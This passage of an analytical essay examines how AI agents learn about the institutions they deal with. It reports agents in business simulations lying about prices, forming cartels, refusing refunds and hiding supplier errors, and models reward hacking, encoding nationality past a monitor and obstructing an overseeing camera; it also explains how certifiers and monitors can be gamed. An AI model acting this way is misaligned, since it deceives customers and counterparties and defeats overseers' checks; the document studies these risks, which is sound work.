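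Andon Labs' September post gives enough detail to date some of these lies. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working with, or if the model's written reasoning showed that it had made the number up. On day 6 of one run, after its supplier refused to discount a soda it had been buying for $1.35, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The competitor matched the invented price.

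By day 6, the agent is unlikely to have learned from experience that suppliers don't check such statements. After honest bargaining failed once, it turned to a tactic that books on negotiation commonly discuss. Only the $1.00 figure came from the run, where the agent had just asked for a discount of that amount.

In another run, Opus 5.5 told a lie on day 200 that relied much more on memory. It had agreed prices with one supplier that were, by its own estimate, about 1.2 times a benchmark. It wanted to open negotiations with the next supplier at about 0.95 times that benchmark, so it multiplied the real prices by roughly 0.79, the ratio of 0.95 to 1.2, and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It did this for a whole range of products, and also claimed that a relationship of about three weeks had lasted months. A forged price list is more convincing when it keeps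 the proportions of a real one, and only an agent with records of real prices could have made this one.

A domain-restricted AI with the same records would have the information to construct such a lie, but it would also need to know that a supplier's price depends on what the supplier believes about other offers. A system that only enters a quantity and a date in a purchase form could not discover this through the form. If it could also send free text, and some messages led to lower prices than others, it might find out by trial and error, but nobody has tested this.

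The clearest case of an agent bringing prior knowledge into a run comes from November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 recalled having read the paper on Vending-Bench, the test it was taking, including how the simulation calculates sales from each product's price. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thought that caution explained only part of this result. Still, the agent knew a good deal about the institution behind the test, and this did not make it better at the task.

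### Price agreements

In the competitive version, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price agreement, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to suppliers it knew to be expensive, then denied this several simulated months later. When a rival ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at a large markup.

Some of this depended on what the agent had learned during the run. To steer a rival towards an expensive supplier, it had to know which suppliers were expensive, and it had learned this innocently, by comparing prices. It used the same tally of supplier prices, which looks like the safest kind of memory, for both purposes. But the tally would have been harmless if the agent had been unable to write to its competitors.

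Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, still joined price agreements, though less often than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 followed in June and reversed the trend. In five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every price agreement, Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies.

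Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to form cartels, but the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

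Fable 5's knowledge that price-fixing is illegal certainly did not come from the simulation. It wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, then moved towards similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices.

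These changes in conduct happened within a run, but the published extracts do not link them to a discovery that nobody enforced the rule. When Fable 5 returned to the idea, the reason it gave was that a price war was squeezing both sides. Commercial pressure had grown, but its estimate of the risk may not have changed. It wrote that the worst outcome of proposing an agreement was that the rival would ignore it. An agent could believe this on the first day, from general knowledge of how such proposals usually go.

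Comparing models gives stronger evidence than reading extracts. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. In four later games, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The opponents differed, but the rules of the simulation and the rewards for colluding were much the same. If feedback during the run had taught Opus 5 to collude, Opus 5.5 should have learned it too. The difference more likely comes from the two models' training.

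One incident comes close to the behaviour of Calvano's algorithms. The news site NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 told a rival it could not and would not enter any agreement to fix prices, while privately planning to match the rival's prices. Competition law in most countries forbids such agreements but usually allows a firm to follow a competitor's price independently. The Q-learning algorithms reached high prices without an agreement because they had no way to make one, whereas Fable 5 could have made one and may have preferred to match prices without it because it knew the law. A regulator looking only at the prices might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

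### Refunds and a complaints channel that never acted

If any conduct in these simulations came from learning that nobody enforces a rule, it was probably refusing refunds. Customers write to ask for refunds on faulty products, and an agent that ignores them keeps the money.

Opus 4.6 offered one customer a refund of $3.50 and then changed its mind, according to the business magazine Inc. In its year-end review, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. This looks like a lesson learned from results, because the agent could not have known in January how much it would save. The lesson did not carry over to the next run, because every run starts with empty notes. In a real company, the agent would still have the review in its notes at the start of the second year.

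Opus 5 went further, paying customers a total of $8.54 across six arena games. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. The games also had a channel for reporting problems to management. According to TechCrunch, as cited by TechRepublic, every message received the same automatic reply confirming receipt and saying that management might or might not act, and management never acted.

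TechRepublic suggests that an agent in this position may learn that complaints do not change anything. That is plausible, and a very simple system could learn it. Suppose each refund costs $3.50, and refusing one might bring a $50 fine with some unknown probability. Refusing pays if the probability is below 7%. A system that starts with a uniform prior and counts only fines will estimate the probability at

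1 / (*n* + 2)

after *n* refusals without a fine. The estimate drops below 7% at the thirteenth refusal. From then on, the system would refuse every refund, with no idea of what a customer or a manager is.

But it has to refuse some refunds to learn that there is no fine. It first estimates the chance of a fine at 50%, which makes refusing look very expensive, so a system that always took the better-looking option would pay every refund and never find out. With the random draws of Thompson sampling, it would refuse about 7% of the time at first and 64% after thirteen refusals without a fine. This kind of gradual learning would appear in the records as refusals that are rare at first and become more frequent.

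Opus 5's total does not fit that pattern well. If refunds were typically about $3.50, the amount Opus 4.6 offered, $8.54 would cover two or three of them. The agent started afresh in each of the six games, so in at least three of them it can't have paid even one refund of that size before it began refusing. It seems to have treated refunds as optional from the start. Its instructions may have encouraged this by making the final balance the only measure of success and setting no penalty for disappointing customers.

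GPT-5.6 Sol received no more punishment for refusing refunds than Opus 5 did, yet it paid $655 in refunds over the same games and still won. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. A lack of enforcement evidently allows this conduct but isn't enough to cause it.

The best evidence that an agent stored and reused a lesson comes from Grok 4.7. Suppliers sometimes sent it the same shipment twice by mistake, and it wrote a policy in its notes of hiding this from them. Whatever its original reason, the note made silence the rule for later deliveries, including ones it might otherwise have reported. Anyone reading the notes could have found the policy.

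The published evidence contains one after-the-fact tally of savings, one written policy and several remarks about missing penalties, but no run in which an agent paid refunds for some months, noticed that refusals went unpunished and then stopped. To find one, researchers would have to run the same model with and without penalties and with and without notes, vary how management responds to reports, and count refusals each month. An agent that kept paying refunds when reports led to action, and stopped only after several reports had led to nothing, would have learned something about enforcement.

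Andon Labs offers another reading, which it describes as speculative. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and formed cartels but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it. The company suggests that what the model refuses to do may depend on how easily others could detect it, not on how much harm it would do. If that is right, the model had already learned, in general terms, what auditors notice, and filtering supplier records would not remove that knowledge.

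### Project Vend

Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, have also tested agents with real customers, who, unlike simulated ones, can call in a lawyer or leave in disgust. Anthropic presents Project Vend as the step from simulation to the physical world, using a small shop in its office to test whether an AI can acquire and manage economic resources.

In the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The model kept notes on its balances and expected cash flow because it could not process the shop's full history at once. It found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money.

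Its failures were almost the reverse of those in the simulation. Employees repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When one pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it understood the point and announced a sensible plan to end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. It also missed an easy profit by not acting on an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

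Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. The shop used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and also opened in New York and London. The agent received a database to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. The inventory system fixed a basic problem, since an agent that can't see what an item cost will easily sell it at a loss.

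Anthropic thought the most useful change was making the agent follow procedures. Before answering a request for a new product, the agent had to look up the price and delivery time. It then quoted customers higher, more realistic prices and longer, more realistic waiting times, and weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic changed the model, the records and the procedures together, so nobody can say how much the records contributed. But the records mostly held simple information, such as costs, dates and orders, all of which a restricted system could use.

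Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on similar models and had similar tendencies, so one was a poor check on the other.

Better records also did not improve the agent's judgement about the law. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, until someone mentioned that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. To prevent theft, it offered to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The model's training data very probably included information about minimum wages, so an agent can evidently have plenty of institutional knowledge and still fail to use it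 when it matters.

Other real machines have run for longer. Andon Labs had seven of them by August 2025, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company monitors them for deception and power-seeking as well as for mistakes. These sales are too small to make a cartel worthwhile, and the agents' customers are close enough to complain in person.

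At the *Wall Street Journal*, the customers were journalists who set out to break the system. One agent ran a kiosk in the newsroom and another acted as its chief executive, with $1,000 to start. The kiosk's agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business went broke. The journalists also forged board documents that stripped the chief executive of its authority, and the agents accepted them. A forged resolution can fool an agent only if the agent knows what a board is, so a program that read only payments and deliveries would have ignored the documents and kept selling.

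## Why is learning about a certifier different from learning about a supplier?

The simulated shopkeepers in Andon Labs' tests dealt with suppliers, customers and rivals, but they never needed approval to sell soda. A pump designer needs a certifier's approval, and knowing how the certifier works can cause a kind of harm that knowing a supplier's habits can't.

If the system learns that supplier A is punctual and orders more castings from it, more castings arrive on time, and they are as useful as if the system had picked A by luck. The certifier, however, provides evidence. A hospital that buys a pump can't recalculate the stresses in its casing, so it relies on the certificate, which is informative only because sound designs pass more often than unsound ones. A system that learns how to get unsound designs certified makes all its certificates less informative, including the ones for its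 sound designs.

### Being good and looking good

The argument for independent audits comes from Kumar and Garrabrant's example of an AI that plans a city's transit system and may use a model of its judges to win their approval. Testing the AI on invented cities first would not show whether it does this, because the team can measure quality only by judging how the plans look. How misleading approval becomes depends on how much easier it is to make a plan look good than to make it good.

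They also put the argument in terms of probability. Suppose we draw plans at random from everything the system might produce and keep those that look good. A larger share of the kept plans will really be good if the system knows a lot about transit and little about its judges than if the reverse is true.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. When a system models its judges, its outputs share more information with the audit, and the audit is less independent. Suppose a pump casing has four walls and the certifier always measures the same one. If a designer doesn't know which wall that is and thins one at random to save metal, it will pick the measured wall one time in four. With the two bits of information needed to identify the measured wall, the designer can always thin one of the other three and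 never be rejected for it, even though the certifier is as careful as before.

Their other comparison is with studying for an exam. If a student studies the material, the test score shows fairly well how much of it they know. If the student studies past tests instead, the score shows an ability to pass tests, and the higher it is, the less likely it is to reflect knowledge of the material. This comparison understates the value of past tests a little, since a student who works through enough varied ones will learn much of the subject. But that depends on how well the tests cover the subject, and the same is true of a certifier's checks.

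Keeping a system ignorant does not completely remove the problem, as Kumar and Garrabrant admit. Even if the pump designer knows nothing about certifiers and forgets every verdict, its developers still see the rejections. They will probably debug the system after a bad run and keep the version whose designs pass. Over several rounds, this favours both sound designs and unsound ones that the certifier wrongly approves. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop" optimisation. They consider it weaker than the optimisation inside a system that models its judges, partly because it happens less often. A team might revise its system five times a year, whereas a system that remembers verdicts can adjust after every one.

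### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 70% of the system's designs are sound, and that the certifier passes 95% of sound designs and 10% of unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved design is sound is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.665 / 0.695 ≈ 0.96

Now suppose that the system learns from its rejections how to get unsound designs through, and their pass rate rises to 60%. The chance falls to

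(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.665 / 0.845 ≈ 0.79

Out of every 1,000 designs, the certifier now approves 180 unsound ones instead of 30. The recorded pass rate has risen from 69.5% to 84.5%, so a manager who looked only at that figure would think the system was improving.

The system could have reached the same 84.5% pass rate by learning to make better pumps, if about 88% of its designs had been sound and the certifier had remained as strict as before.

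| Per 1,000 designs | At the start | Better at passing | Better at pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound designs | 700 | 700 | 876 |
| Sound designs approved | 665 | 665 | 832 |
| Unsound designs approved | 30 | 180 | 12 |
| Pass rate | 69.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Chance that an approved design is sound | 96% | 79% | 99% |

The outer-loop pressure can mislead developers in the same way. If they had both improved versions and kept the one with the higher pass rate, they would be choosing at random. If the unsound pass rate were 61% instead of 60%, they would pick the worse designer.

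A system could get 60% of its unsound designs approved without knowing what the certifier measures, by making trivial changes and resubmitting them. If an unsound design has a 10% chance of passing each time and the certifier's mistakes are independent, it has a 61% chance of passing at least once in nine attempts. Nearly all the sound designs would eventually pass too, so the chance that an approved design was sound would again be about 79%. In practice, a reviewer who has noticed a thin wall once will probably look for it again, so resubmitting alone would get fewer unsound designs approved.

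### Learning the standard or learning the test

Suppose a casing is sound only if all four walls are at least 12 millimetres thick, but the certifier measures only the wall beside the outlet. After a rejection, an AI can raise the pass rate by learning something about the standard, that this wall is too thin, or something about the test, that only this wall is measured.

| Outlet wall | Other three walls | Sound? | Verdict |
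|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 10 mm | No | Reject |
| 12 mm | 12 mm | Yes | Pass |
| 12 mm | 10 mm | No | Pass |

A system that has learned the standard will submit the casing with four thick walls, and one that has learned the test can submit the casing with a single thick wall. Both casings pass, so the developers can't tell from the verdicts whether their system has learned the standard or the test. If the system is also trying to save metal, it has a reason to prefer the unsound casing.

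The system itself faces the same ambiguity. It can find a hidden threshold from rejections alone, and with a few more submissions it could discover that the other three walls don't affect the verdict. That could be because those walls don't need to be thick, or because they do and nobody measures them. A general language model would produce both explanations, but a domain-restricted AI with no concept of an inspection might be able to produce only the first, and would then model pumps incorrectly. The casing would be just as likely to crack as if the AI had intended to deceive someone.

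The system's own stress calculations should contradict that belief. If its developers reward it for approvals, the certifier's verdicts will gradually override those calculations. But if they require every design to pass the stress calculation first, the system will reject a wall that is too thin even if the certifier would approve it. A written reason from the certifier would also help, because "all walls must be at least 12 millimetres" states the standard without revealing which wall the certifier measured.

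### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen is the best-documented human case of learning the test. In its January 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company accepted a statement of facts as true. According to that statement, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 when their supervisors realised that they could not meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. The supervisors knew that regulators would test the car by running it through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory.

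The engineers wrote software that recognised the sequence. During a test, the car ran its emission controls in a mode that met the limit, but on the road it switched to a mode that made them much less effective. For a larger engine, engineers at Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi made the car inject less cleaning fluid in ordinary driving, which let the fluid tank stay small and left more room in the boot. American law calls such software a "defeat device". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in its violation notice that the software's inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

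Feedback from cars on the road helped Volkswagen cheat more precisely. In 2012, parts began to fail in these cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode during ordinary driving. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

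Some engineers objected in 2006, and others later raised concerns about the steering-wheel feature. According to the statement of facts, a supervisor answered the early objections by telling those present, in substance, not to get caught. A system that optimises for approvals would not raise the objection unless its developers had given it a reason to.

Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that routine official testing did not expose the software and that outside researchers later raised the problem. Those researchers, Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. They did not name the cars in their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), but Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the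 team, later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

In the laboratory, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, both well below the limit of about 0.043. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Cold starts usually raise emissions, but they don't explain the gap because the researchers warmed up the engines before the road tests. Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and were careful not to generalise, but the Volkswagen software turned out to be in about 590,000 American cars. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

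A pump casing can't detect that it is being measured. Volkswagen's engineers also knew exactly what they were doing, which a restricted system might not, and they had a published procedure to work from, so they did not have to infer it from rejections. Still, the certificates failed in the way Kumar and Garrabrant's argument would predict. The cars' test results showed that the software could recognise a test, but gave almost no information about their emissions on the road.

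### AI systems and their graders

AI systems also exploit the checks on their work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines two rates from the tracker with others from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

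| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest rates are encouraging, but Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wants them very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent had the same chance of cheating on each of 100 jobs as in these scenarios, a rate of 0.8% would make it slightly more likely than not to cheat at least once.

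The figures also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of the models covered, at 11%, while Grok's was 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models on one test than for predicting how often a particular pump designer would cheat.

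The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations, counting any action that was out of scope or against the rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. A setup error made one model's task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to reach the institute's own evaluation systems that it triggered a security alert.

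AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concludes that training matters a good deal. It also reports that, when asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. A developer who asks an AI pump designer whether it has been gaming the certifier should therefore not put much weight on the answer.

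These were general models with plenty of prior knowledge about tests. To see whether feedback itself teaches a model to exploit a check, researchers have to train one on a flawed grader. *Steering RL Training* (2025) does this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The researchers rewarded it for solving programming problems but left a flaw that let it get the reward by tampering with the check. They neither told it to cheat nor trained it on examples of cheating. The model learned to exploit the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run they observed, and afterwards did so 79% of the time in evaluation.

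That result doesn't always recur. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* scored models' answers with two checkers, one secure and one insecure, and used the difference between the scores to measure gaming. Unless prompted to look for flaws, the models learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all. In one run, the difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward. How fast a system learns to exploit a check probably depends on how easily it can find the flaw by chance. If a certifier always measures the same wall, a cost-cutting designer could find that flaw without looking for it.

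Learning to game one check may also affect a system's behaviour elsewhere. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Nobody has tested this on a system that knows only engineering, which would have fewer other ways to misbehave.

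### Certifiers want applicants to learn their rules

Certifiers would object to much of this argument because, in their view, they do most of their good through what designers learn about them. They publish standards so that manufacturers will follow them, and they explain rejections so that the next design will be better. A pump designer that learned nothing from its rejections would keep submitting pumps with thin walls, wasting everyone's time and occasionally getting one approved.

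The objection is right about standards. In the earlier calculation, learning the standard raised the share of sound designs from 70% to 88% and made a pass more reliable. But real feedback will often teach both the standard and the test, and the gain from learning the standard has to be large to make up for the harm from learning the test. If the pass rate for unsound designs rose from 10% to 60%, about 93% of designs would have to be sound for a pass to be as reliable as it was at the start.

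Volkswagen's case suggests that it is safer to publish a standard than the details of the test. The limit on nitrogen oxides was public, and knowing it helped honest manufacturers build cleaner cars. The harm came from knowing the exact driving sequence, which let Volkswagen's software distinguish a test from an ordinary journey. A certifier can likewise publish the rule that all walls must be 12 millimetres thick without announcing which wall it will measure.

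The certifier can do better still by choosing which wall to test at random after the design arrives. A casing with one thick wall and three thin ones would then fail three times out of four instead of always passing. A system that learned only from verdicts would find that a thin wall anywhere can lead to rejection, so learning the test would be much the same as learning the standard. Even if it knew the whole procedure and remembered every past verdict, it could not predict which wall would be tested next. Some temptation to make one wall thin would remain, because such a casing would still pass three times out of four.

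Car regulators have moved in this direction. Volkswagen's settlement with the EPA required it to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it. *Ten Years After Dieselgate*, by the International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the original study, describes road testing of all new passenger cars in Europe from 2019 and similar programmes in India, China, Korea and Japan. It also reports that some diesel vehicles certified to the strictest standards still emit two to four times the permitted nitrogen oxides. That is a big improvement on 35 times, although the figures come from different vehicles and tests.

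Varying the tests may help less with software. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy, then compared ways of detecting it. Extra tests that the agents had not seen improved detection very little. A language model that read the agents' work was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating. For a pump, the equivalent would be a reviewer who reads the whole stress calculation and asks why three of the walls are thinner than the fourth.

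Secrecy also becomes less effective over time if the system remembers past verdicts. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but a certifier reveals something about its method with every verdict. If the certifier measured the same secret wall every time, a pump designer with persistent memory could identify that wall within a few dozen ordinary submissions, provided the walls varied independently. That information would then be available to every site that shared the memory.

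## Is there a principled line between useful adaptation and dangerous knowledge?

Which wall the certifier measures is a fact about an institution, and so is supplier A's punctuality. Developers who want their pump designer to learn about A's punctuality but not about the wall need a rule that tells the two apart. Four facts that the system might pick up in a year of work make a convenient test for such a rule:

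- A delivers 90% of its orders on time.
- A is late when its largest customer orders.
- The certifier measures only one wall.
- The certifier never follows up complaints.

Both facts about A help the system get castings on time. Knowing about the wall would help it get unsound designs approved, and knowing about complaints would let it predict that nobody will follow up on a pump that should have failed. A good rule would therefore allow the facts about A and forbid the facts about the certifier. This division is somewhat debatable, because a system could use A's dependence on one customer to pressure A, and an honest system that found a crack in an approved pump would benefit from knowing that writing to the certifier is a waste of time.

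The table lists six candidate rules and how each sorts the four facts. For the rules about horizon and influence, "allows" means the system may use the fact in the job at hand. The last row assumes a cap just large enough for the tally of deliveries from suppliers A, B and C.

| Rule | What the system may do | 90% on time | Largest customer | One wall | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Learn about things, but not about people or organisations | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
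| Form | Keep records of outcomes, but not explanations | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Horizon | Use a fact for this order, but not to shape later ones | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Influence | Use a fact about an organisation, but have no reason to change the organisation | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Target | Learn about any organisation except those that check its work | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
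| Amount | Carry over at most a fixed number of bits | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

### Things, but not people

Read strictly, a ban on learning about organisations forbids too much. A is an organisation, so the ban excludes even its on-time rate. Developers might keep the rate by rewording it as a fact about castings, such as "parts with A's stamp arrive on time nine times in ten". But if they allow such rewording, the ban excludes hardly anything. For example, "the certifier measures only the outlet wall" can become "designs with thick outlet walls pass", which is a fact about designs.

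Scott Garrabrant has made a strong case for drawing the line by subject. He later explained that his 2019 post with Kumar had probably failed to convey his main reason, which is that safe and dangerous reasoning about people are very hard to tell apart. He thinks a boundary around subjects such as transistors and scanning technology may be clear enough for overseers to police, even in a system far more capable than they are. That boundary would exclude all the dangerous reasoning while perhaps leaving enough that is useful.

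In a public conversation with Rohin Shah in 2021, Garrabrant said that with twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to tell, by looking inside a system, whether it is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system is manipulating its overseer or helping in the intended way. *Thoughts on Human Models* also argues that bugs are more likely to lead to the worst outcomes in a system that has detailed information about what people want.

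Shah replied that modelling people is a matter of degree, and the degree depends mainly on the task. A system for sales or marketing will model people no matter how its developers train it, and a system for physics will do so much less. He was happy to steer AI towards science and engineering for this reason. But he doubted that anyone could build a good general reasoner without letting it learn from people, and he thought a plan relying on human oversight was over 100 times more likely to work. He also pointed out that the most capable systems might not stay ignorant of people, because a system seeking more resources would have a reason to study the outside world and could learn about people quickly once it started.

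Shah and Garrabrant agreed that oversight teaches a system about its overseers. If people judge only results, their feedback can be fairly independent of them, but if they also judge how the system reached those results, the feedback reflects how they think. Shah guessed, with a number he admitted making up, that this might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add about 1% to a sales system. Garrabrant argued that his approach had different kinds of risks from human oversight and that too few people were studying it, though he did not claim it was likely to succeed.

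On Shah's scale, designing a pump is near the physics end and bargaining with a foundry is near the sales end, so the developers' choice of tasks may matter more than any filter. Garrabrant's boundary is clearest for a system that receives no feedback from organisations. Once the system receives their verdicts, an overseer has to decide whether "thick outlet walls pass" is a thought about pumps or about the certifier.

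### Relying on a secret

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered a more targeted use of ignorance in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). If people train an AI to answer questions by rewarding the answers they think are correct, it might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a person would say, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. He worried that prediction could be easier to learn. An AI that knew nothing about people would have no model of them to reuse, so it might learn to answer honestly instead. Likewise, a pump designer that knew nothing about its certifier might have to rely on making sound pumps.

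Christiano accepted that hiding information would defeat some of his own arguments for expecting the instrumental policy, but advised against relying on it because anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and the training questions alone may be enough to work out how people see the world. More generally, he distrusted methods whose safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner. He compared this to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by hoping attackers never find out how it works. He preferred methods that would be safe even if the AI understood people well.

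He contrasts obscurity with hiding a secret key, and a certifier can do either. A certifier that always measures the outlet wall and tells nobody is relying on obscurity, and a few dozen verdicts could reveal which wall it measures. Picking a wall at random for each casing would give it something like a new key every time. This suggests that rules about what a system may know are most needed where an institution has been careless about what it reveals.

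A commenter on Christiano's post asks how anyone could confirm that a system is ignorant. The obvious method is to have an adversary, usually another AI, try to extract the forbidden facts from the system's internal workings. But an adversary that already knows what people are like can supply the facts itself, and nobody can repeat the training in worlds where people are different. If the adversary has little time or computing power, the system may also hold the facts in a form that the adversary can't read.

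This problem is much easier for a single fact about a certifier, because developers can create those other worlds. They could simulate four certifiers, one that measures the outlet wall and three that each measure one of the other walls, and train a group of copies on each certifier's verdicts. An adversary guessing at random which group a copy came from would be right a quarter of the time. A much higher score would show that the copies had learned which wall their certifier measured. A score near a quarter would be encouraging, though a better adversary might still be able to tell the groups apart.

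### Records without explanations

A rule that allows outcome records but forbids explanations lets the system keep the delivery tally and all its benefits. It excludes the fact about A's largest customer, even though knowing it would let the system order a week earlier. That fact could in principle enter as a record, such as "late in seven of the eight weeks when that customer ordered", but only if someone gave the system data on another company's orders.

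The rule works poorly in the certifier case. Suppose a log gives the four wall thicknesses and the verdict for each of 40 designs, and the certifier rejected exactly those with a thin outlet wall. The log doesn't explain the rejections, but a program that uses it to predict the next verdict will behave as if it knew which wall the certifier measures. Similarly, a program could learn that complaints go unanswered from a record as bare as "Complaints sent: 60, replies: 0".

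Compliance is easy to check if the system's memory is a table of numbers with fixed columns. It is harder to check if the memory is free text, as an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The researchers trained a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to process invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

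With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor almost never flagged it. The model was conveying nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's as a cause for concern. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's performance fell sharply. The monitor may not have caused the model to hide nationality, because the model also hid it in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentioning it. A notes field meant only for outcomes could carry information about the certifier in the same way, and a person reading the notes might see nothing wrong.

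### This order and no further

The loan experiment was a test of the rule about horizon. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action with the best total of present and future rewards. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the future rewards and adds a judgement by an overseer:

action = the *a* that maximises *r*(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

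Here *s* is the current situation, *r* is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take actions that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would. Models trained this way did not covertly include nationality in the loan summaries.

In another test, a model first wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With the short horizon, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it had never seen. In a third test, an agent in a simple grid world with two blocks had to push one into a hole, watched by a camera that would then end the task. Agents with long horizons learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into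 the hole for a double reward, but agents with the shortest horizon did not.

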